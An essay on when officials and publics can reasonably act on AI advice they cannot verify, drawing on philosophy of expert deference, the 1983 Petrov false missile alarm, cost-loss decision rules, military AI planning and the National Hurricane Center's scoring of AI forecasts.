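# When publics and governments should act on AI recommendations they cannot verify

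## Acting on advice that cannot be checked

Governments take much of their advice from *opaque advisers*, which are sources, human or machine, whose reasoning the person advised cannot follow. Ministers have long acted on epidemic models, economic forecasts and the advice of specialists in fields they never studied, and they now also receive forecasts, analyses and proposals from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Deference* means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser gave it, without checking it. Philosophers have debated deference to human experts for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing when a government may reasonably defer to a machine comes from their work.

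Suppose that in March an AI system advises an official in a water ministry to lower a large reservoir by four metres before the snow melts. The empty space will hold back a flood if the system is right, but if it is wrong, farmers downstream will lose their summer irrigation for nothing. The system drew on snow measurements, satellite images and decades of river records, and nobody in the ministry can work out how it got from these to four metres.

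The official might still check some things. She could check the answer by waiting to see how much water comes down, but that would be too late for a decision due in March. She could check the reasoning if someone could set it out in steps that a hydrologist could test. She could check the adviser's *track record* by comparing its past recommendations or forecasts with what happened. And she could ask about interests: who built the system, who pays for it, and whether a power company that profits from the turbines had a say in its design. An adviser can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

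### Answers that need no trust in their source

Mathematics has the clearest cases in which people cannot follow an AI's reasoning but can check its answer. Lean is a computer program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. An AI system can write a Lean proof many thousands of lines long that no mathematician has read in full. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. People still have to make sure that the theorem as written in Lean is the one they meant and that the kernel works, but this takes much less work than reading the proof. A mathematician who accepts the theorem on this basis relies on Lean and hardly defers to the AI.

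Some advice to governments can be checked before anyone acts on it. If an AI system proposes a railway timetable, a clerk with ordinary software can confirm that no two trains need the same platform at the same minute. Most policy advice cannot be checked this way. Advice to lower a reservoir by four metres rests on measurements that may be off and on assumptions about the weather, and it can be tested only after the decision, if at all. Even then, the result may be ambiguous. When a government closes a border on an adviser's word and no epidemic follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the closure worked or no epidemic was coming. The reservoir advice also includes a value judgment about how many dry fields a lower risk of flooding is worth, which no proof checker can settle. Officials must usually judge such advice by the adviser's reasoning, track record and interests.

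### Believing experts

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's conclusion if they have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the inquiry behind the conclusion, could not do it, and does not understand the evidence. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society learned more. Experts also depend on one another in this way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events involving charmed particles. Collecting the data took about 50 person-years, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained.

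Hardwig concluded that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert settle them, because only the expert can judge whether they are any good. He made an exception for doubts about the expert personally, such as whether she has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He noted that such doubts matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test her arguments directly and will find her out.

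That leaves laypeople with little basis for choosing between experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who can rarely judge the premises. She can notice when one expert answers every point and the other does not, and Goldman accepted this as some indication of superior knowledge. He was much warier of relying on quick, smooth replies, which coached witnesses also give. The same caution applies to a language model, an AI system that produces text, because it can write fluently whether or not its conclusion is right.

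Agreement is worth less than a head count suggests. Suppose that an expert endorses true claims of some kind 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. Her endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a novice who began at even odds should move to 80%. A second expert with the same record, working independently, multiplies the odds by four again, which brings the novice to about 94%. Goldman's point concerns what happens without the independence. The second expert's multiplier is

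When one adviser has already endorsed a claim, the strength of the evidence added by a second adviser's endorsement is the probability that the second would endorse the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the second would endorse it if it were false. Both probabilities are conditional on the first adviser's endorsement.

If the second expert copies the first, both probabilities are 1, the multiplier is 1, and the novice stays at 80%. A second expert who follows the first 40% of the time, whether or not she is right, also adds nothing. A ministry that consults two AI systems may therefore be wrong to take their agreement as confirmation. *Correlated error* is the tendency of two advisers to be wrong together because they share data, assumptions or training, and the second opinion is worth less as it increases.

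On interests, Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This is one of the easier kinds of evidence for a novice to get, because she can often find out who paid for a study. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder for her to see.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence, although a novice would seem to need expertise to tell whether past answers were right. He argued that she can verify a record without becoming an expert, because a statement she cannot assess at one time can be obvious to her later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell.

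The solution depends on everyone eventually being able to see the right answer. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on AI and misinformation, describes the circularity that arises when they can't. An AI system's designers must know that its process is reliable to know that it has correctly flagged a claim as misinformation, but they must know that the flagged claims are misinformation to know that the process is reliable. They need an independent way to establish one or the other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) raises a more general doubt about Goldman's programme, questioning whether novices who try to choose between conflicting experts reliably reach a better justified judgment.

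Where records do exist, they need careful reading. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated and still be useless. *Skill* corrects for this by measuring the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. If using last year's figure to predict a river's spring peak gives an average error of 200 cubic metres per second, and the AI system's average error is 120, the system has a skill of 40%. Both measures hold only within a *tested range*, the kinds of question and conditions on which the adviser's record is based. For example, a record from forty ordinary springs is weak evidence of how well the system will predict the peak in a spring with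 twice the snow of any of them.

### Reliability without insight

People can ask a human expert for reasons, and the expert's colleagues can judge them, but nobody can check some computations this way. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that bear on its result. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. The paper distinguishes two ways this can happen. She may lack access to the steps, because they go by too fast or take up too much memory, or she may have access but be unable to check them all in the time available to a human. Most large simulations are essentially opaque to humans.

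A sceptic would conclude that nobody is justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek reply with a version of *reliabilism*, Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who gets a good espresso from a reliable machine will probably get another good one next time, and doesn't need to know how the pump works. On their account, researchers may believe the output of a reliable simulation without having followed the computation.

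The burden then shifts to showing that the simulation is reliable, and they name four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of similar methods, and expert knowledge. Verification compares the program with the mathematical model it implements, and validation compares a model's output with observations that were not used to build it. They rate these two as stronger evidence than expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic.

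Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models give the same result. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the population model put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the timing. That seems somewhat generous, because the simulations started from identical initial conditions, and an error in those would have affected both. *Independent replication* means reaching the same conclusion with a separately built model, separate data or both, and these simulations were built separately but did not use fully separate data. *Reproduction*, which means running the same model again and getting the same output, is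 even weaker evidence because it can rule out a mistake in running the program but not one in the model itself.

Applying this account to AI advice raises two further difficulties. Nobody wrote down a model of the river for a neural network to implement, so there is little to verify in the strict sense, and trust must depend more on validation and the track record. But validation needs data, and Durán and Formanek concede that in fields where data are scarce, such as climate science, justification comes largely from expert judgment. Many policy questions are of that kind. They also admit that they cannot say where the chain ends when reliable methods are used to justify other methods. Unlike traditional reliabilists, they insist that a researcher who calls a method reliable must give reasons for thinking so. A public official should surely meet the same demand, since she has nothing to show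 anyone else if a system merely happens to be reliable.

### Trust and reliance

People often frame the question as whether to trust AI. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance. To trust someone is to rely on her good will, but one can also rely on a person's habits, fear or greed, as shoppers may rely on a grocer's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves. Trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* lists several objections to Baier's account, including that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Most philosophers nevertheless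 agree that trust is reliance with something added.

Several writers conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if trust requires the right kind of motive, AI systems are not appropriate things to trust. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a tool can have the commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trusting an artefact is a category mistake, and warns that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see the systems as human. By contrast, the philosopher Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain, given a sound inductive basis. Another philosopher, Fan, replies that a system's opacity makes trust in it inappropriate. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger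 than Fan allows.

Much of this dispute is about whether to use the word "trust" or "reliance". Baron's grounds for trust look very like what the others would call grounds for reliance, and the water official needs the same evidence either way. But the distinction is useful in deciding how closely to check an adviser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some point, the more one monitors and constrains a person, the less one trusts that person. Constant checking can therefore damage a relationship with a human adviser. A forecasting system poses no such risk, so a ministry has no reason to hold back from checking it.

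### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what an official should do with her own opinion once she has good evidence that an adviser is more reliable than she is. According to *preemption*, an authority's verdict should replace her own reasons, while the *total evidence view* holds that she should weigh it together with them. Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and Lackey (2018) sets out the position before attacking it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Zagzebski compares preemption to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still has her reasons for driving on, such as being in a hurry, but she does not weigh them against the red light when deciding whether to stop.

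The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose an official is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, an adviser is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of questions: 27% on which only the adviser is right, and 7% on which only the official is. The official scores 70% if she always sides with herself, 80% if she does so in a random half of the disagreements, and 90% if she always defers. Raz argues more generally that a person's error rate falls to the authority's level wherever she follows the authority and stays at her own wherever she overrules it. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while humans choose green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time.

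Lackey also argues, following Paulina Sliwa, that the judgment we use to weigh reasons may itself be unreliable. For example, a minister who badly wants a full reservoir before an election will find her own reasons for keeping it full unusually persuasive.

Lackey objects that preemption would make it rational for members of a cult to believe their leader, provided that his teachings survive their own reflection. Preemption also leaves a person with no way to recognise an absurd instruction. Zagzebski answers that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can reach that judgment only by comparing the prescription with everything else she knows, which Lackey says "just sounds like weighing". Someone who has set aside her own evidence for years is also badly placed if she later loses faith in the authority.

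Lackey raises two objections to the track-record argument. First, a person could give the authority's word enough weight to always outweigh their own reasons, and they would be right just as often without replacing those reasons. Second, some policies produce better results than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong.

The second point is correct, but it sets a high standard for the person deferring. In the example above, the official gains from overruling the adviser only if some sign distinguishes the 7% of questions on which only she is right from the 27% on which only the adviser is right. The sign would have to appear nearly four times as often, per question, in the first group as in the second. If the adviser were right 99% of the time, it would have to appear more than forty times as often. A strong feeling of certainty is unlikely to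 meet that standard, but a specific fact that the adviser lacked might.

Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers, much as jurors treat expert witnesses, and judge them partly by how well they explain, listen and answer questions. This has some appeal for human experts, but it is a risky test for AI because a language model may do all three well and still be wrong.

### Lange's rule for AI

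In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the total evidence view to machines and argues that the standard objections to preemption are more serious with AI. A system with an impressive record may seem infallible, and its users may assume that it has already considered their own reasons. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might put them on guard. If it gives only a verdict, a doctor who replaces her reasoning with that verdict is left with no reasoning. The first two problems can lead to *over-reliance*, which means following an adviser more than its accuracy warrants. When the adviser is a machine, researchers also call this automation bias.

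His rule covers systems that already count as authorities, meaning that they have shown themselves more reliable than the user in some domain. The user should withhold or revisit deference if any of these conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors in the system;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
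- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

In 2025 Lange thought few systems qualified. He required sustained accuracy in the domain, a mechanism for continuing checks, and a way for users to notice when a condition applies. Narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation came close. Greater capability alone does not meet these requirements, because a model must still build a record in each domain. The rule concerns only belief. How sure a government must be before it acts depends on the harm that error and delay would cause.

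The official can apply the first two conditions using the system's record. For the third, she must ask whether the rival authority is comparably reliable, remembering that two systems trained on the same data may agree when they should not. The fourth is more troublesome. Lange rejects preemption, but "otherwise, the user defers" is in practice what Zagzebski recommends, and Zagzebski also lets people drop an authority when they have reason to doubt it. They therefore differ mainly over the fourth condition. Read loosely, it lets preemption's critics claim the accuracy that comes from deferring while still letting users overrule the system whenever they feel strongly, because nearly everyone believes they have considered something the system missed. Opacity makes this worse, because if nobody can follow the system's reasoning, nobody can show that its answer took the point into account.

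The fourth condition avoids most of this trouble if it covers only specific facts that the official can show were missing from the system's inputs. If one of the dam's spillway gates jammed yesterday and the system's data end last week, the jammed gate qualifies. Her sense that the snow "looks light this year" does not, since it is not a specific fact and the system already has the snow measurements. Lange suggests giving new evidence to the system and asking for an updated assessment, much as Hardwig's layperson raises an objection and lets the expert judge it. This works only if the system changes its answer for good objections and keeps it for bad ones. Lange also suggests that users weigh their own reasoning against the system's conclusion, but that brings back the problem of telling the 7% from the 27%. The narrow reading makes the fourth condition defensible, but it will apply much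 less often than officials are likely to think.

### The public's dependence on the government

The official defers to the AI system, and the public then defers to the official. Hardwig's formula extends to such chains, so a citizen can have good reasons to believe that the ministry has good reasons to believe that the system is right. He added that a sound chain must end with someone who has the evidence. Here it ends with a machine, and no person has the evidence for the four-metre forecast in a form she could state. The ministry can have evidence that the system is reliable, namely its record, validation and tested range. If the ministry publishes this evidence, outsiders can examine it. Otherwise, the official may be justified in believing the forecast while citizens have no comparable grounds for accepting the order that follows from it.

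Few citizens would read the validation data in any case. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls nonexperts' trust in information from experts "external trust" and argues that it depends on a network of people who pass knowledge on and contest one another's accounts. For AI advice, these people need enough access to evidence, such as the validation data, to contest claims about the advice.

Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that the oncologist may know it. But she thinks the oncologist should not flatly assert it, because an expert who makes such a statement must be able to answer questions about it. A minister who announces the reservoir order solely because the system recommended it is in the same position, except that the patient could go and ask the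 colleague. Citizens may have a claim to reasons as well as to accurate decisions. If the fields dry out and the flood never comes, there may also be an *accountability gap*, in which a decision does harm and nobody can be made to explain it, correct it or answer for it. The farmers cannot sensibly accuse the forecasting system of betraying them, but they could accuse the ministry if it knew of a weakness in the system and kept quiet.

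## Act, wait or check first: the false missile alarm of 1983

Once an official has decided how far to believe an adviser whose reasoning she cannot see, she must still choose whether to act on the advice, ignore it, or spend time and money checking it first. The best choice depends on how likely the advice is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In 1983 a Soviet officer had only minutes to decide whether to believe a computer warning of a nuclear attack.

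### The night of 26 September

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership at most 15 minutes to respond. The Soviet Union wanted satellites because they could detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch and might extend the response time to 30 minutes. Petrov's centre had to judge whether a satellite warning was genuine before forwarding it.

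Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It soon reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov looked for confirmation. According to a case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, readings from other satellites matched the warning, but bad weather prevented visual confirmation and he had no supporting radar data. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Thirty years later he told a reporter for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that he knew he had been right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

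Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. He also knew the system was new and faulty. Chatham House reports that 12 of the system's satellites had already failed. Even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get that rating and he doubted a real one could have done so in those conditions. He was still unsure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

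The number of missiles was much better evidence of a false alarm than the lack of radar confirmation. Ground radars could not have detected even real missiles in the first minutes, because the missiles would still have been below the horizon. The number resembles the kind of specific fact that can justify overruling a more reliable adviser, since the computer's rating apparently did not factor in whether an attack with five missiles made sense.

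Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile site in Montana. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like rocket exhaust. As other clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. The five alerts were therefore correlated errors, and the later ones added almost no evidence to the first. Chatham House's statement that other satellites agreed is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they would have seen the clouds from different angles.

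The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. It gave operators a second view of the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflections could not obscure both views at once.

### How close it came to a launch

Accounts differ on what Petrov did. In the BBC interview, he said he had reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and the Arms Control Association writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have reached the General Staff without him, because in Petrov's later account the General Staff seem to have been calling him for information.

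The larger dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The BBC describes retaliation as Soviet protocol and as almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Several levels of command stood above Petrov, and any of them might have recognised the error. If they had all believed the alarm, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to be sent but was not itself an order to launch. Podvig says the leadership would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

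Chatham House likewise reports that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack, not on warning. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists a launch-on-warning strike among the main options in Soviet doctrine, but adds that the Soviet Union would have decided to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear strike. Podvig's account is the most detailed and probably the best guide, although it describes how the procedure was supposed to work. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had mistaken a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

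### What an alarm is worth

An alarm from an accurate system can be more likely false than true if the event it warns of is rare enough. How often an event occurs, before taking any warning into account, is its *base rate*. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is under way on 1 in 10,000 occasions, and that the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions without one. In a million occasions, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms would be genuine, so an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

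Petrov's point about the number of missiles can be added to the same calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles and 50% of false alarms would show so few. The small number is then 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack, and the chance of attack falls from 9% to about 0.4%.

Other changes have equally large effects. If political tension raised the base rate to 1 in 1,000, the original alarm would mean about a 50% chance of attack. If instead the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 10 on nights when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up, an alarm on such a night would mean only about a 0.1% chance of attack. Even an accurate yearly average for the false-alarm rate can therefore be badly wrong for the night when someone has to use it.

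Nobody had reliable figures for any of this. No nuclear missile attack had taken place, so neither side could compare its system's warnings with real attacks. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, which came from computer tests and worn-out chips at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the Soviet and later Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches.

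### The cost-loss rule

Even a good estimate of the probability is not enough to decide what to do. A 9% chance that a bridge will collapse is a good reason to close it, although the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic. Weather economics has a simple rule for such choices, called the *cost-loss rule*.

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Acting incurs C whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing incurs L only if the event happens, so its average loss is pL. Acting is therefore better on average when C is less than pL, which is when p exceeds C/L.

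Suppose the water official can put up temporary barriers around a town for 10 million euros, which would prevent 100 million euros of damage in a flood. She should put them up if the chance of a flood is above 10%. If the AI system estimates a 30% chance and she believes it, doing nothing costs 30 million euros on average, compared with 10 million for the barriers.

She might instead send a team into the mountains to measure the snow. Suppose this check costs k million and shows for certain whether a flood is coming. She then pays for barriers only if they are needed, which happens 30% of the time, so checking costs (k + 3) million on average. Acting at once costs 10 million, so the check is worth up to 7 million. It would be worth nothing if its result could not change her decision.

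Checking also takes time. If part of the town floods before the barriers are ready, the delay might add 40 million to the damage whenever the warning is true. Checking then costs an average of k + 0.3 × (10 + 40), or k + 15, so acting at once is better even if the check is free. More generally, if waiting adds D to the damage of a real event, checking beats acting at once when k is less than (1 − p)C − pD. Here (1 − p)C is the average saving on needless precautions, and pD is the average harm from delay.

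All of this assumes that the forecast is well calibrated, which forecasters can establish only by comparing many forecasts with what happened. The table shows the average cost of each choice, in millions of euros, when a check costs 2 million.

| True chance of flood | Act at once | Do nothing | Check, if waiting does no harm | Check, if waiting adds 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
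| 30% | 10 | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 60% | 10 | 60 | 8 | 32 |

Suppose the system says 30%, but floods follow only 5% of such forecasts. An official who trusts it and acts at once will spend 10 million on average, when doing nothing would have cost 5 million. If waiting does no harm, she can avoid this mistake by checking first, which costs the least in all three rows. If waiting adds 40 million, her best choice depends on the true chance of a flood: she should check first if it is 5% and act at once if it is 30%. Mistaking a 30% chance for a 60% chance would make no difference, because acting at once is best at both. The official therefore doesn't need the system to be perfectly calibrated, but she does need to know whether its errors are large enough to change her choice.

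The calculation is very different for a nuclear launch, because firing back would not have stopped missiles already on their way and would have started the war if the alarm was false. The harm a launch could do was therefore at least comparable to any loss it could prevent, so even a high probability of attack would not have justified one. Waiting would have settled the question within half an hour. In a real attack, the harm from waiting would have depended on whether enough Soviet forces survived to respond. If Podvig is right that the leadership planned to wait for explosions, this plan was a more important safeguard than Petrov's judgment, because it left time for someone to discover the mistake.

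### Keeping options open

The calculations so far count only the direct harm from a mistaken action. Some actions also remove options that the official would want later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this loss of options should count against an irreversible decision, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

In another invented example, a dam would be worth 60, and the valley it would flood is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. A survey next year will show which. Building now yields 60, and never building yields 50 on average. Waiting for the survey yields 80 on average, because the government can then keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore the best plan unless the year's delay reduces that value by more than 20. It has this advantage only because the survey could change the decision.

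Inaction can be irreversible too. A reservoir's outlets can release only so much water in a day, so an official who waits until late April may be unable to make room for the flood. Climate policy has the same problem on a larger scale. A government that invests in the wrong power stations is stuck with them for decades, but the carbon dioxide its country emits while it waits will stay in the air for much longer.

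The objection is right. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever step leaves the better choices open, which may be a partial action rather than delay. The official could lower the reservoir by one metre now and decide about the other three when new snow measurements arrive. The Soviet preliminary command was also a partial step, because it made a launch possible without ordering one. Such steps also carry risks. According to the National Security Archive, the American false warnings set off alert measures by bomber and missile forces, and the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors.

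### Where the rule runs out

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, and for unprecedented events there may be no good way to estimate one. Preparing for the worst case instead gives no guidance when every choice could end in catastrophe. In 1983, Soviet leaders risked ignoring a real attack if they waited, and retaliating for an attack that had not happened if they launched.

Another response is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have. The official's regret is 10 million if she puts up barriers and no flood comes, and 90 million if she does nothing and the flood comes. Following this method, she would put up barriers every spring, even in a drought, because the method doesn't account for how likely a flood is.

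It is usually more sensible to start with the threshold, the probability above which acting is the better choice, and judge whether the risk exceeds it. The official may be unable to say whether the chance of a flood is 20% or 40%, but she only needs to know whether it is above 10%. If she can only place it between 5% and 20%, she does not know which choice is better and has a strong reason to check first. This approach still fails when the threshold is extremely low, because if a disaster would be bad enough to justify action at a probability of one in a million, hardly anyone can say with confidence whether an unprecedented event is more likely than that.

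The rule also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. If farmers lose 10 million so that a town can avoid an expected loss of 30 million, the rule favors doing so, even if the farmers never agreed to it. The government can partly answer their objection by compensating them, since the gain would cover their loss and leave 20 million over, but it cannot compensate people who die. People may also disagree about which losses to count. A Soviet calculation that left out American deaths would have made a launch seem much less harmful than one that included them.

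For this reason, a ministry should ask an AI system for probabilities separately from recommendations wherever it can. Officials cannot inspect the value judgment in a recommendation if they cannot follow the system's reasoning. If they have the probability, they can set C and L themselves and defend those figures in public.

### Plans that commanders cannot follow

Military advice makes this separation harder, because an AI system may propose a whole plan, and no single probability can sum up a plan's value. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025), a US Army War College chair holder and an Army officer, expect advanced systems to produce plans that are sound but look wrong to experienced commanders. They argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand, and that the system's explanation may be a comforting story unrelated to how it produced the plan. Commanders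 must then either act on plans they don't understand or reject them and risk losing to an enemy who accepts such advice.

Their main historical example is General Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant marched his army away from its supply lines and General Sherman expected disaster, but the city fell. They also cite a move by AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go. Experts first thought the move was a mistake but later recognised it as pivotal.

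Both examples were chosen in hindsight because they succeeded. Many plans that look reckless to experienced officers are reckless, and a commander needs to know what share of such plans succeed. AlphaGo had also learned from many games, each with fixed rules and a clear result, and no system has a comparable record in real wars. Sherman knew Grant and had reasons to trust him that he would not have had with an unfamiliar machine.

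As a safeguard against blind trust, Hill and Blair would have several independently developed AI systems analyse the same problem. A plan would go through only if the systems agreed, and humans would scrutinise the problem if the systems disagreed. They borrow the idea from artillery, where crews fire only when separately calculated solutions match. But artillery calculations rest on well-understood physics, and an observer can see where the shell lands. Military AI systems may have learned from the same histories and war games, so they may make the same mistakes. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but the decision would then return to a commander who, by Hill and Blair's own argument, may be unable to judge the competing plans.

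They also worry about speed, citing a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. In terms of the cost-loss rule, they claim that waiting greatly increases the damage. That may well be true when a ship has seconds to respond to an incoming missile. It is much less plausible for a decision to start a war, where a few hours of questioning could do far more good than harm.

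The United States and China have both said that humans should stay in control of AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the official Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement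 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Bessent's wording requires very little of the human. An officer with thirty seconds, no other evidence and orders to confirm whatever appears on the screen would count as a human being involved. Petrov was instructed to go by the computer's readouts, but he was useful because he had a few minutes to think, knew the system's faults and was willing to disagree with it.

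## AI hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasting is probably the best-supported case of a government deferring to an opaque AI system, partly because each forecast can be checked against the storm's actual path within days. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, first used AI weather models in its daily work in 2025. One of them, built by Google DeepMind, has since predicted storm paths more accurately than the center's own forecasters at most lead times.

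Meteorologists cannot say why the model does so well. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says this makes him and his colleagues uncomfortable, because "we like to know *why* you're getting the right answer". They do have the model's record, which is unusually good evidence because of how the center scores forecasts.

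### Learned models and physical models

A conventional weather model starts with the current state of the atmosphere and uses a supercomputer to solve, step by step, the equations that govern how air moves. Meteorologists couldn't check all the arithmetic, but they know the equations and can ask whether a predicted turn in a hurricane's path makes physical sense.

An AI weather model also starts with the present state of the atmosphere, but it does not solve those equations. Its developers train it on reanalyses, global records that combine decades of observations. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the model learns how pressure, wind and temperature relate to one another across space and time, and uses those relationships to estimate what comes next. Once trained, it runs much faster than a conventional model, so forecasters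 can produce an *ensemble*, a large set of slightly different runs whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The center's comparisons use the average of DeepMind's ensemble.

Hogsett, the center's science officer at the time, says that the center and its partners tested the AI models thoroughly before using any of them for operational decisions, but he describes the tests only in general terms. Forecasters then began consulting the models during the 2025 season as they gained experience, so the season was partly a trial. Some of the AI systems were still under development, and the forecasts from some often arrived too late to use. The scores the center published afterwards are stronger evidence than the tests because anyone can examine them.

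### How the center scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the center forecasts the storm's position and strongest winds at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, specialists compare each forecast with the "best track", a reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same time. The best track involves some judgment and can differ from a storm's position at a given moment by five or ten miles, which matters little for a forecast three days ahead. Each forecast is on record before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can adjust it to match.

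Average error alone is a poor guide, because some storms are much harder to predict than others. The center therefore also scores a simple program called CLIPER5, which extrapolates from the storm's recent motion and the habits of past storms. The program uses no information about the current atmosphere, and the center treats its accuracy as what a forecaster with no skill could achieve. The center calculates skill against this baseline:

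skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

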